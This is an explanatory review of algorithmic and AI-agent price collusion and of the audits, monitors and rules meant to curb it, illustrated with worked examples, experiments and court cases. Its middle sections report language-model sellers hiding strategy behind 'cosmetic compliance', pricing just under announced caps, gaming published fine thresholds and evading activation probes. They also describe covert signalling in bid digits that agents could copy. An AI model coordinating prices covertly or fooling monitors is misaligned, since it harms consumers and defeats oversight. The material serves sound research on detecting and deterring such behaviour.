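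Regret audits suit this arrangement because each seller can submit its log separately. A joint audit requires the overseer to combine several sellers' logs and match them by time. If the combined logs leaked, each seller would get a detailed view of its rivals. Even published totals could help sellers collude, as the trade association's totals did in the earlier two-seller example.

An overseer might also ask for access to the pricing software. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a joint audit in which the overseer stops two sellers' algorithms from learning and tests how they respond to every possible pair of previous prices. The overseer needs neither the source code nor knowledge of costs and demand.

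When two sellers each choose among three prices, there are nine possible price pairs. In one competitive equilibrium, all nine lead directly to both sellers charging the lowest price. In two collusive examples, seven of the nine lead first to a price war and then back to the high price. An auditor can recognize this bottleneck without knowing which prices are high. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning algorithms, three measures of such patterns had absolute correlations of 0.57 to 0.67 with the standard profit-based measure of collusion.

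The method's main weakness is that it misses collusion supported by the threat of a permanent price war, because the algorithms never return to the high price after a cut. In the three-price game, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method classifies as competitive contain such a threat. The method would also be hard to apply to language-model agents that respond to long histories and written notes, since an auditor couldn't test every possible input. For those agents, auditors might need monitors that read messages or internal states.

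Limiting what rivals see could also reduce collusion directly. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when sellers update their prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on which data their algorithms use to set prices. The paper presents this as support for regulating market transparency and the data that algorithms can use.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a rule blocking every indirect exchange of information would go too far. Suppose a rival behaves one way for 100 days and another way for the next 100. One action earns 0.5 a day in the first period and loses 1 a day in the second. Another loses 1 a day and then earns 1 a day, and a third always earns 0. No fixed action earns more than 0 in total, but Hartline and colleagues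 show that an algorithm without swap regret must earn at least 50. It does this by responding to changes in its own profits, which reveal something about the rival.

They prove that a broad class of learning algorithms can't avoid using such information in some games, even when each algorithm observes only its own payoffs. The proof relies on specially constructed games, so it doesn't show how much this matters in ordinary markets. They recommend that regulators test the data that deployed algorithms produce, exempt algorithms that pass, and look more closely at software vendors that serve several competitors or combine their confidential data.

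## Experiments with monitors watching groups of agents

A monitor watches agents as they work and may be able to step in, whereas an auditor reads records afterwards. Some monitors see only the agents' actions, such as setting prices. Others also see the agents' messages, the reasoning they write before acting, or their activations (the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output).

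Monitors also differ in what they can do. Suppose seller A wants to charge 10 when the competitive price is 8. A monitor might log the price, ask A to revise it, veto it, or allow it but fine A. The last three responses help only if the monitor can tell that 10 is too high. If it doesn't know the sellers' costs and vetoes only prices above 9.50, both sellers can charge 9.50 indefinitely.

### Three models under the same interventions

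In *Oversight is Not Compliance* (2026), Anto and Vazquez compared passive logging, a single request for revision and a hard veto in a repeated pricing market with two sellers. They tested three language models, and the best intervention differed by model.

| Model | What happened to prices | How the model's notes treated the regulator's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | A veto brought them to the competitive level | As something it had discovered about the market |
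| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | A revision request moved them past the competitive level | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | They stayed above the competitive level under every intervention | As a wall to stay just under |

Next to the result for GPT-5.4 mini, the abstract gives effects on an index of supracompetitive pricing: −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for revision. If these figures describe that model, both interventions lowered its prices, the veto by about twice as much as revision, but neither lowered them enough. The abstract doesn't explain the index's scale, so we can't convert these effects into prices.

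A veto therefore differs from a revision request in more than strength. An intervention chosen by testing one model could be a bad choice for another, so an overseer would have to test again whenever a company changed its model. The behavior of GPT-5.4 mini also suggests that announcing a cap is risky, because the cap is a public signal and two sellers looking for a common price could settle just below it.

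### What stated reasoning reveals

Anto and Vazquez also compared the agents' private notes, their public justifications and a structured flag that agents could use to disclose what they were doing. Sometimes the public justification left out strategic reasoning that appeared in the notes, which Anto and Vazquez call cosmetic compliance. In other cases, even the notes did not make the strategy clear. The flag was the most informative of the three, but none reliably showed how an agent had understood the rule.

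Agents' stated reasoning may not reveal collusion even when it accurately reflects their behavior. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares what pricing agents say they are considering with what drives their prices. With three sellers, GPT-5's stated reasoning matched its behavior more closely than that of any other model tested, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level.

For example, suppose A writes, "B charged 10 yesterday, and a cut would probably start a price war, so I will charge 10." This may all be true, and a monitor that checks for lies or secret agreements would find neither, even though this reasoning keeps the price high. A monitor that flags any mention of a price war would catch A, but it might also flag a seller that was only explaining why it had matched a rival's discount.

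*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that we can't verify how human executives reach collusive prices either, and that enforcement against tacit collusion targets conduct rather than thought. This is a reasonable argument for giving prices more weight than agents' stated reasoning, which can still serve as supporting evidence. Agents can also communicate differently when they are watched, so a monitor that works in a test may work less well once agents know about it.

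### A written ban and enforceable rules

*Institutional AI* tested fines in a market where two firms choose how much of two products to make. It builds on a version by Lin and colleagues in which each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity of that product. Suppose one firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, both prices are about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70 and each firm earns 1,800.

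The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialization and each product's market concentration exceeded their competitive levels. The complete division in this example would rate 4, or severe. They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They ran each pair 15 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

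In one condition, the firms had no rules. In another, their prompts banned collusion and market division but set no penalty. In the third, a program compared the firms' quantities with fixed thresholds and applied a published schedule of penalties. A firm first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Two rounds of improvement earned a credit that could reduce a fine by one level. Both firms received notices about their status every round.

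| Condition | Mild | Moderate | Strong | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 11.1% | 17.8% | 21.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 11.1% | 20.0% | 24.4% | 44.4% |
| Enforceable rules | 47.8% | 27.8% | 18.9% | 5.6% |

The written ban prevented few severe cases, if any. The difference was only five runs out of 90, which could easily be chance. Under the ban, the average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. Enforceable rules lowered the average for all six pairs.

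Under the paper's condition, a penalty deters collusion when its probability times its size is at least the gain from colluding. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round. A fine of 35% of a firm's profit would cost it 630, so the chance of a fine would have to be at least 56%. If the fine took all of the firm's profit, a 20% chance would be enough.

The firms could read the rules but did not always obey them. The program imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which told firms how to regain good standing.

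A more serious problem is that the program fined firms partly for specialization and concentration, and the researchers measured success by the same two quantities. Suppose both firms in the example made 30 units of each product. Prices would be 70, as high as when they divided the market, and each firm would earn 1,500, more than under competition. But neither firm would specialize and no product would have a dominant seller, so the published rating would be 0, indicating no collusion. The program might still catch this pair, because it also checked for firms that kept their quantities too similar.

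The firms' total profit was 16% lower under enforceable rules than without rules, which suggests that they competed more, but the fines account for some of that drop. *Institutional AI* warns that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds. Because the thresholds are published, firms know exactly what to avoid.

Models could also learn anticompetitive pricing from published antitrust papers and cases before they enter a market. Fish and her colleagues raise this possibility in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), their study of GPT-4 sellers.

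### What markets with two sellers can show

Both experiments with interventions used markets with two sellers, where collusion should be relatively easy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that patient language-model sellers raised prices by 22% in pairs and 36% in groups of three, but only 11% in groups of four and 3% in groups of five. It also found that language models did not sustain collusion when competing against Q-learning sellers. If most real markets are like these larger or mixed ones, a monitor would have much less collusion to remove than in a two-seller experiment.

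The number of sellers alone doesn't determine whether prices exceed the competitive level, though. In Lee's market, four Claude sellers charged 44% more than the competitive price on average. The two studies used different models and demand formulas, and either difference could explain why their results differ.

One small market is enough to show that a written ban can fail, or that the same veto can affect two models differently, but not that a schedule of fines would work elsewhere, especially since the researchers chose the schedule after trial runs in that same market. They used fresh runs for the final comparison, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still depend on having two firms that cannot exchange messages, sign contracts or leave the market.

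### Reading several agents' activations

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, looked for signs of collusion inside the models. In their main setting, a committee of four agents votes between two options. In half the runs, two of the agents first meet in a private channel, with instructions to steer the vote toward a particular option and hide their plan. The 50 scenarios cover 17 fields, including medicine, finance and the military.

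Rose and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that turns an agent's activations into a suspicion score, and combined the scores of the four agents in each committee. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For example, if one committee scores 1.2, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.1, and another scores 1.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, the second has the higher maximum, but the first has the larger gap, 1.1 against 0.8. Which committee looks more suspicious depends on whether collusion leaves a strong trace in one agent or weaker traces in several. The researchers tried five methods, and none was consistently best.

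The measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes were trained only on the committee runs.

| Test | Best method's AUROC |
|---|---|
| Committees in fields left out of training | 1.00 for all four models |
| Blackjack with signals hidden in table talk | 0.99 to 1.00, depending on the model |
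| Six new kinds of task, such as code review and stock promotion | 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the model |
| The same new tasks with eight agents, two of them colluding | 0.64 (one model tested) |
| Agents that approve each other's work without instructions to collude | 0.73 (one model tested) |

The blackjack result is the strongest evidence for looking inside the models. A Claude Sonnet monitor that read the transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games, even after it had seen examples of collusion from the committees. However, the table overstates how well looking inside the models would work in practice, because it shows the best method for each test, and an operator would have to choose one in advance.

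A monitor with a high AUROC can also have a poor detection rate when false alarms have to be rare. With Llama-3.1-70B on the new tasks, the best method caught 38% of collusive runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one committee in 1,000 colluded, then among 100,000 committees the monitor would catch 38 of the 100 collusive ones and wrongly flag 999 honest ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. The 1% rate is itself uncertain because the new tasks included only 36 honest runs, and one false alarm in 36 runs is a rate of almost 3%.

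Rose and colleagues propose accumulating evidence over time but leave testing to future work. The monitor starts with a value of 1 and, after each meeting, multiplies it by how many times more likely the scores are under collusion than under honesty. If they are twice as likely each time, the value reaches 128 after seven meetings. In an honest group, the expected value never rises above 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. A monitor that raises the alarm at 100 can therefore run indefinitely without exceeding that false-alarm rate. But the guarantee requires a good model of how honest agents score, which is hard to obtain for unfamiliar tasks.

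The probes may partly detect that an agent has received instructions to collude. The researchers varied the wording of the scenarios to reduce this problem, and also tested a setting without such instructions. Pairs of agents judged each other's work over several rounds, but a bug prevented them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent still approved the work in a way the researchers counted as collusive. Agents put the coordination into words in only two of those rounds. Three of the five probing methods did no better than chance. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of the approvals may have been poor judgment instead of collusion, in which case the probes had less collusion to detect.

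Agents that know about the monitoring may be harder to catch. Rose and colleagues cite a later study by Das and colleagues in which the probes still mostly ranked collusive runs above honest ones, but the share of collusive runs caught at a fixed threshold sometimes dropped sharply.

Activation monitoring needs access to every agent's activations while the agents run. A company that runs all the agents on open-weight models has this access, and a developer has it for its own models. But if two agents use models from different providers, neither provider can see both agents' activations, and a regulator would need both providers to cooperate. It therefore seems better suited to teams of agents within one company than to the agents of competing sellers.

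### Borrowing measures from human institutions

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts the measures people use against collusion into five groups. Several of these measures depend on identities or records that AI agents often lack.

| Measure | Example among people | What it would need for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines and bans from public contracts | An identity that survives copying and updates |
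| Leniency | Immunity for the first firm to confess | A lasting identity and logs that an agent can't invent |
| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical screens of bids | Records that an overseer can match across agents |
| Market design | Sealed bids and limits on price announcements | Few records, but a way to tell whether bidders are separate |
| Governance | Signed declarations of independent bidding | A person or company that answers for the agent |

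Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation study by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning platforms stopped colluding almost entirely when the penalty for charging more than the market average was large enough. But sanctions that grow with each offense require the overseer to recognize repeat offenders, and Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could change a sanctioned model by 1% and release it under a new name. Under the schedule in *Institutional AI*, a seller that did this after each fine would never pay a fine of more than 35% of a round's profit.

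The obvious solution is to penalize the company instead of the agent. Idowu and colleagues worry that it would be unfair to penalize a company for coordination it never programmed, but that concern is weaker if the company kept the extra profit and could have tested its agent beforehand. Courts can also sanction individual people. In an Australian case that Idowu and colleagues describe, a court banned the former heads of two waste companies from managing corporations for five years.

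Leniency programs rely on each conspirator fearing that another will confess first. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving immunity to the first agent that breaks with a collusive pattern and hands over its logs. This may work poorly on copies of one model, which often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and might all stay silent. And if an agent can write its own logs, it could invent a conspiracy to have a rival punished.

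Changes to market design depend much less on identifying agents. With sealed bids, a cartel member can undercut its partners before they can react, whether a person or an AI agent places the bid. The European Commission made container shipping companies stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, and a platform could stop agents from announcing theirs. Encouraging new sellers to enter is harder to adapt to markets with AI agents. When a fourth mobile operator entered the French market in 2012, it broke up the coordination among the other three, but a fourth seller running on the same model as its rivals might join their coordination.

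Governance measures depend most directly on people. Some authorities require bidders to certify that they have not consulted competitors, which makes a false statement easier to prosecute. An AI agent could write the certificate, but only a person or a company could be held to it, and the person who signs it might not know what the agent did.

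## Evidence from real markets where prices or data were shared

Governments have sometimes changed who can see the prices in a market, and economists have compared prices before and after the change. But demand, costs and the number of sellers may change at the same time, so a good study needs a way to rule out other explanations.

### When governments publish prices

The few firms that produced ready-mixed concrete in each region of Denmark used to compete through secret discounts. The national competition authority saw this as a sign of weak competition, and in 1993 it decided to collect and publish each firm's actual prices for two grades of concrete in three regions. Average prices of those grades rose by 15% to 20% within a year of the first publication, as Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997).

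Stigler's argument about secret price cuts would predict this rise in prices. Before publication, a producer that lost an order could only guess whether a rival had offered a discount, and afterwards it could check. Albæk and colleagues also considered whether a business upturn or a shortage of capacity had raised prices, but found that neither explained much of the increase. The published figures covered only five to seven firms, so the conclusion depends heavily on how well the researchers ruled out these causes.

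Chile's price-disclosure rule for petrol stations allows a better comparison because it took effect at different times in different places. In 2012, the government began to require stations to post their prices on a public website and to update them within 15 minutes of any change (Economics NZ, 2021). Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, could therefore compare stations that already had to disclose their prices with stations that did not yet have to.

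Disclosure raised stations' margins, the gap between their prices and costs, by 9% on average. If the margin were a tenth of the price, drivers would pay about 0.9% more. The Danish figure refers to prices, so the effect there was much larger. Margins rose least, and in some places fell, where drivers searched most for cheap petrol. Incomes were higher in those areas, so the policy probably cost poorer drivers more.

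Mandatory disclosure lowered fuel prices in Germany. Petrol stations there have had to report price changes in real time since 31 August 2013, and the competition authority passes the data to services that drivers can consult (Bundeskartellamt, *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*). *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) combined a market model with data on prices, stations and what drivers knew, and used French stations as a comparison. After the first few months, the reduction settled at between 1% and 2% for both petrol and diesel.

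### Why the same rule can raise or lower prices

Publishing a price informs both buyers and rivals. To separate the two effects, suppose sellers A and B again have a cost of 4 per unit and can charge up to 10, but only some of the ten buyers compare prices. The others split evenly between the sellers regardless of price.

If four buyers compare prices, each seller has three who don't, and can always earn 18 by charging them 10. Competition for the other four leaves each seller with an average profit of exactly 18, so buyers pay 7.60 on average. If an app raises the number who compare to eight, each seller has only one buyer who doesn't. Its average profit falls to 6, and the average price falls to 5.20.

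The app also shows A's price to B. Suppose both charge 10 and a share s of buyers compare prices. If A cuts its price slightly, it gains 30s a day until B notices. If the sellers then compete forever, A loses 30s a day compared with colluding. Because the daily gain and loss are equal, whether the cut is worthwhile depends on how long B takes to notice, not on s. With a discount factor of 0.9, collusion again survives a delay of at most six days, so sellers can collude if they notice a cut the next day but not if they need ten days.

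| Buyers who compare prices | Average price if sellers notice cuts after ten days | Price they can sustain if they notice the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 7.60 | 10 |
| 8 of 10 | 5.20 | 10 |

An app that only buyers use would move this market down the left-hand column, but if sellers also used it, the market could move to the right-hand column. If the sellers could already see each other's prices, the app would give them no new information and could only help buyers.

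The example is too extreme to describe Chile, where buyers' search seems to have limited the increase in margins even though sellers could see every price. In the online appendix to *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, Luco therefore varies the share of informed buyers and the time sellers need to spot a rival's price cut, and calculates the price the sellers would agree on.

In Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter's *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, an earlier version of the German study, disclosure lowers prices more when fewer buyers were already informed. This may be one reason for the small long-run effect in Germany, where about a quarter of consumers had already used an app or website to compare fuel prices in 2013.

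### Choosing who sees what

A government can choose to publish only some prices. Martin (2020), in *Market Transparency and Consumer Search*, used German petrol prices to estimate what would happen if drivers saw only the cheapest offers. Stations would have to compete for a place on the list, but drivers might miss a slightly more expensive station that was much closer. Drivers did best when they saw the cheapest 20% of prices, which reduced their spending by 1.2%. This figure comes from a model fitted to the data, and stations might respond in ways that the model leaves out.

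Taking data away from sellers can also backfire. After an antitrust case about petrol retailers in Australia, one company lost access to detailed, frequently updated data on its rivals' prices, while the others kept theirs. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, find that competition weakened and margins rose. They argue that losing the data committed the company to its prices, because it could no longer respond quickly to its rivals.

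An example shows how commitment can raise prices. Suppose A and B have no costs and sell similar but not identical products. Each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 4 and earn 32. If A sets its price first and B can respond, A knows that B will charge more when A does. A then charges about 4.29 and B charges 4.07. A earns 32.1 and B earns 33.2, so both gain at the buyers' expense.

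An overseer who wants to restrict a data feed should therefore consider what happens if only some sellers lose it. The Australian result doesn't show that margins would also rise if every seller lost the feed, because then no seller could watch and respond to the others.

### Petrol stations that adopted pricing software

German petrol stations are also the best-studied real market for pricing algorithms. Automatic pricing software became widely available there in 2017, four years after every station began reporting its prices in real time. A station's software could therefore follow rival stations' prices closely.

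*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how margins changed when gas stations adopted algorithmic pricing software. No public record shows which stations adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in pricing behavior, using a method explained in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022). For example, a station might change its price four times a day until mid-2017 and nine times a day from then on, and also start responding faster to its rivals. Most of the changes they found came at about the time the software became widely available, which supports the inference but doesn't prove it for any single station.

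Stations that adopt software may also differ from those that don't. A station that expects strong demand might buy software and raise its margin for the same reason. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from decisions at its brand's headquarters, which probably depend less on conditions at a single station. The method would still give misleading results if a brand changed other parts of its pricing strategy when it introduced the software.

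Adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. The abstract of an early working-paper version of the study, by Assad, reports a 9% increase. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did. A 28% rise would, for example, take a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 10 cents.

| Market | Effect of adoption on margins in the early version |
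|---|---|
| Station without local competitors | None found |
| Two stations, one adopts | None found |
| Two stations, both adopt | 28% increase |

This pattern is more informative than the average effect because it suggests that the software changed how stations competed. If the software had only predicted demand better, a station without competitors should have benefited too. In the early version, margins in two-station markets started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, possibly because the algorithms needed time to learn, as Q-learning algorithms do in simulations.

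The price data can't show which mechanism was at work. The stations' software might have punished price cuts, or each program might have matched its rival so quickly that cutting prices no longer won customers. In a simulation, researchers can force one seller to cut its price and watch the response, but at a petrol station they would need the owner's cooperation or a cut that happened for an unrelated reason, such as a software fault.

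### Messages in the digits of bids

Bidders can use public bids to send messages. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 licenses for mobile-phone services. Bidding ran in rounds and stayed open on all licenses until nobody wanted to raise any bid. After each round, bidders could see who had bid what, and they could set their own bids to the exact dollar.

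US West and McLeod were competing for a license in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. Most bids in the auction were in whole thousands of dollars, but US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licenses in which it had previously shown no interest, and on which McLeod held the highest bids. McLeod could tell from the last three digits that US West was bidding there because of Rochester. McLeod stopped bidding in Rochester and outbid US West for the Iowa licenses, so US West made its threat without paying anything.

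In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz (2002) use the term code bidding for sending a rival a message in the last digits of a bid. The digits are cheap talk, since a bid of $313,378 costs practically the same as one of $313,000. But the rest of the bid commits the bidder to pay if nobody outbids it, so the bid can back up the message by making the rival pay more.

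Only a small fraction of bidders regularly used such codes or retaliated against rivals in other markets, but those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum for sale and paid significantly less for their licenses overall. Signalling may not explain the whole price difference, because these bidders may have differed from the others in other ways. US West's two bids are much clearer evidence of signalling, because it is hard to think of another reason for those digits.

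The codes were easy to find because they were on the public record. But an auditor who saw only the Iowa bids might have noticed the odd amounts without understanding them, because interpreting them also required the list of market numbers and knowledge of the contest in Rochester. In 1998, the Justice Department brought and settled antitrust cases against three other bidders that it accused of using similar codes.

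The FCC first responded by making bidders choose from a short menu of amounts, so they could no longer encode messages in the spare digits of a bid. But a company could still retaliate by bidding on a rival's licenses, and the rival might understand why without a code. Cramton and Schwartz therefore recommended hiding bidders' identities. In a large 2008 auction, the FCC did not reveal who had placed each bid until the auction was over.

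Hiding identities limits what bidders can learn from one another's bids. A company might value a license more if it knew which technology its neighbors planned to use, or if it saw that a well-informed rival also wanted it.

AI agents could use small variations in a price or a bid in the same way. Rounding is an easy defense against codes in the digits, but it wouldn't stop agents from signaling through the timing of their bids or their choice of what to bid on.

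### The flash crash

Shared signals can also lead traders to act together and produce a result none of them wants. On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already down more than 4% for the day when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reported their investigation in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

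Their account begins at 2:32 p.m., when a large investor started to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The investor used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The sale took about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same investor had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts with a method that took price and time into account.

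High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the investor's algorithm sold faster.

To see how this feedback works, suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute. If each contract that the algorithm sells goes directly to a long-term buyer, the algorithm will settle at a rate S where

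S = 0.09 × (10,000 + S),

or about 990 contracts a minute. If fast traders resell each contract five times on the way, each sale adds six trades to the volume. S in the brackets becomes 6S, and the rate nearly doubles to about 1,960. With twelve trades per contract, the rate would keep rising for as long as the algorithm had contracts left to sell.

Prices, like trading volume, linked the behaviour of different trading systems. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved sharply, so there were fewer buyers just as selling increased. Traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the fall from futures to shares. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

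All of this can be explained without any agreement. Each program followed its own rule, and many of the firms lost money. Every trader could see that volume was high, but not how much of it was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. A joint audit would have shown that the traders' actions were strongly related, as Xu and colleagues found for bidders in Ethereum auctions, but this relationship would not have been evidence of collusion.

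The futures exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Selling pressure eased during the pause, and prices soon began to recover. The pause didn't require anyone to identify a culprit or understand any trader's program. A pause like this would do little against tacit collusion, because sellers who keep their prices steadily high never trigger it.

The exchange disputed the regulators' account, objecting that the investor's sales were a small part of the total volume. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Such orders make it look as if many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

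### Software that pools rivals' data

Shared pricing software may have access to sellers' confidential data as well as public prices, which would let it act as Sugaya and Wolitzky's disclosing intermediary.

RealPage supplies American landlords with software that recommends rents. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and several states sued it for violating antitrust law, and in January 2025 they added six landlords to the case. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), filed that November, presents a proposed settlement with RealPage that is meant to stop the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents, and to end practices that align prices among competing landlords.

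REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* lists the terms the department announced. The table shows how the three main limits apply to A and B, two competing landlords in the same city.

| Limit | Rule | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Live use | The software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it determines rents | Recommending a higher rent to A today because B has few empty flats |
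| Age | Developers may train its models only on nonpublic data at least 12 months old, and not on active leases | Learning from the rent that B's current tenants pay |
| Geography | Its models may not estimate effects for areas smaller than a state | Learning from landlords' pooled records that tenants in one district will accept higher rents |

The limit on live use does the most to prevent landlords from responding to one another through the software. The age limit would be weak on its own. If landlords discount the future by 10% a year, a dollar of profit a year from now is worth 90 cents to them today, well above the 50 cents that collusion requires in the example with two sellers. Old data can also help a model learn how tenants respond to rent increases, and that knowledge may still be useful a year later. The geographic limit makes what the model learns less precise.

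In meetings about its software, RealPage must also stop discussing pricing strategies or market trends drawn from nonpublic data. The Justice Department says RealPage must accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the lawsuit against property managers that used the software. The monitor matters because tenants can't see which data went into a recommendation.

The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) asks how much data entered by landlords the settlement still lets RealPage use in live operation, and how the settlement's terms would prevent RealPage from setting common pricing rules. The second question would remain even if no data passed between landlords. If the software told every client to keep 5% of its flats empty instead of cutting rents, it would still be a coupling signal, and landlords would behave alike without knowing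 anything about one another.

The three limits also apply only to nonpublic data, so advertised rents remain available. German petrol stations could raise their margins in a market where every price was public, so a ban on pooling may not be enough to restore competition. Unlike posted petrol prices, though, advertised rents may differ from what tenants pay after discounts, so confidential leases can reveal secret price cuts like those once common among Danish concrete producers.

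The government settled with RealPage before a trial, so the settlement doesn't establish how much the software raised rents. The case against the landlords has led to further settlements, including one with Willow Bridge Property Company, described in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (July 2026).

### Two courts and the same software company

Two US appeals courts have considered Cendyn's hotel-pricing software and reached different results. Both cases concern Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so plaintiffs must show an agreement as well as high prices. An agreement can be horizontal, between competitors such as two hotels, or vertical, between firms at different stages of supply, such as a hotel and its software provider.

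In the first case, hotel guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. They originally alleged a horizontal conspiracy but dropped that claim on appeal, as Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025) explains. This left only the vertical agreements in which each hotel licensed the software. The guests argued that they only had to identify such a contract and allege that prices had risen afterwards.

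The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025). The court found that the guests had not alleged that the licenses limited how hotels could compete for guests or changed their incentives to do so. The guests also did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential information with others. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the court's analysis might have been different if they had alleged that the software pooled competitors' data. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026.

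The second case concerns casino-hotels in Atlantic City. A lower court dismissed it, partly because it found the complaint very similar to the one in Las Vegas. The Third Circuit reversed that decision on July 29, 2026, in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The guests allege that the hotels continuously sent their current, non-public prices and occupancy to Cendyn's software, which combined these data to recommend a rate to each hotel.

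Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The software company is the hub, the hotels are the spokes, and an agreement among the hotels forms the rim. Without that agreement, the hotels only have separate contracts with the same supplier. The lower court had found no such agreement, but the Third Circuit held that the guests had alleged enough facts to make one plausible.

The alleged rim consists partly of what the hotels knew about each other's knowledge. According to the complaint, each hotel knew that its recommendations drew on its competitors' confidential data, and knew that the competitors knew this too, which is two steps toward common knowledge. This matters because a hotel has less reason to fear being undercut if it expects its rivals to follow recommendations from the same source.

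The guests also allege that hotels accepted the recommended rate 90% of the time. Staff needed special permission to override it, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so. The 90% figure shows the software had a lot of influence, but by itself it is weak evidence of an agreement, because a hotel might accept just as many recommendations from a good program that used only that hotel's data.

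The price evidence could also have other explanations. The hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. US consumer prices rose by about 14% over those three years, so the increase after inflation was closer to 9%. However, prices had allegedly begun to rise before the pandemic, at a time when occupancy was falling.

The court found this especially suspicious for casinos. When a room stays empty, an ordinary hotel loses only the room rate, but a casino-hotel also loses what the guest would have spent on gambling, so it should have more reason to cut its rates. The court wrote that it could think of no explanation other than collusion. But the annual reports it cites show that casino revenue fell from about 72% of the total in the 2017 report to 55% in the 2019 report, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. The hotels may have come to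 rely more on room income, although higher room rates would also have increased the share from rooms.

### The defense that common software is not an agreement

The hotels adopted the software at different times between 2004 and 2018, which makes a conspiracy less plausible. They also kept final control over their prices. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported them in court, asked whether petrol stations that use the same spreadsheet formulas, or retailers that read the same market survey, would be breaking the law.

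This objection is serious because firms often buy the same product for good reasons. If the law treated every resulting similarity in prices as an agreement, firms might have to choose worse software just to differ from their competitors. The same problem would arise for AI agents that share a base model.

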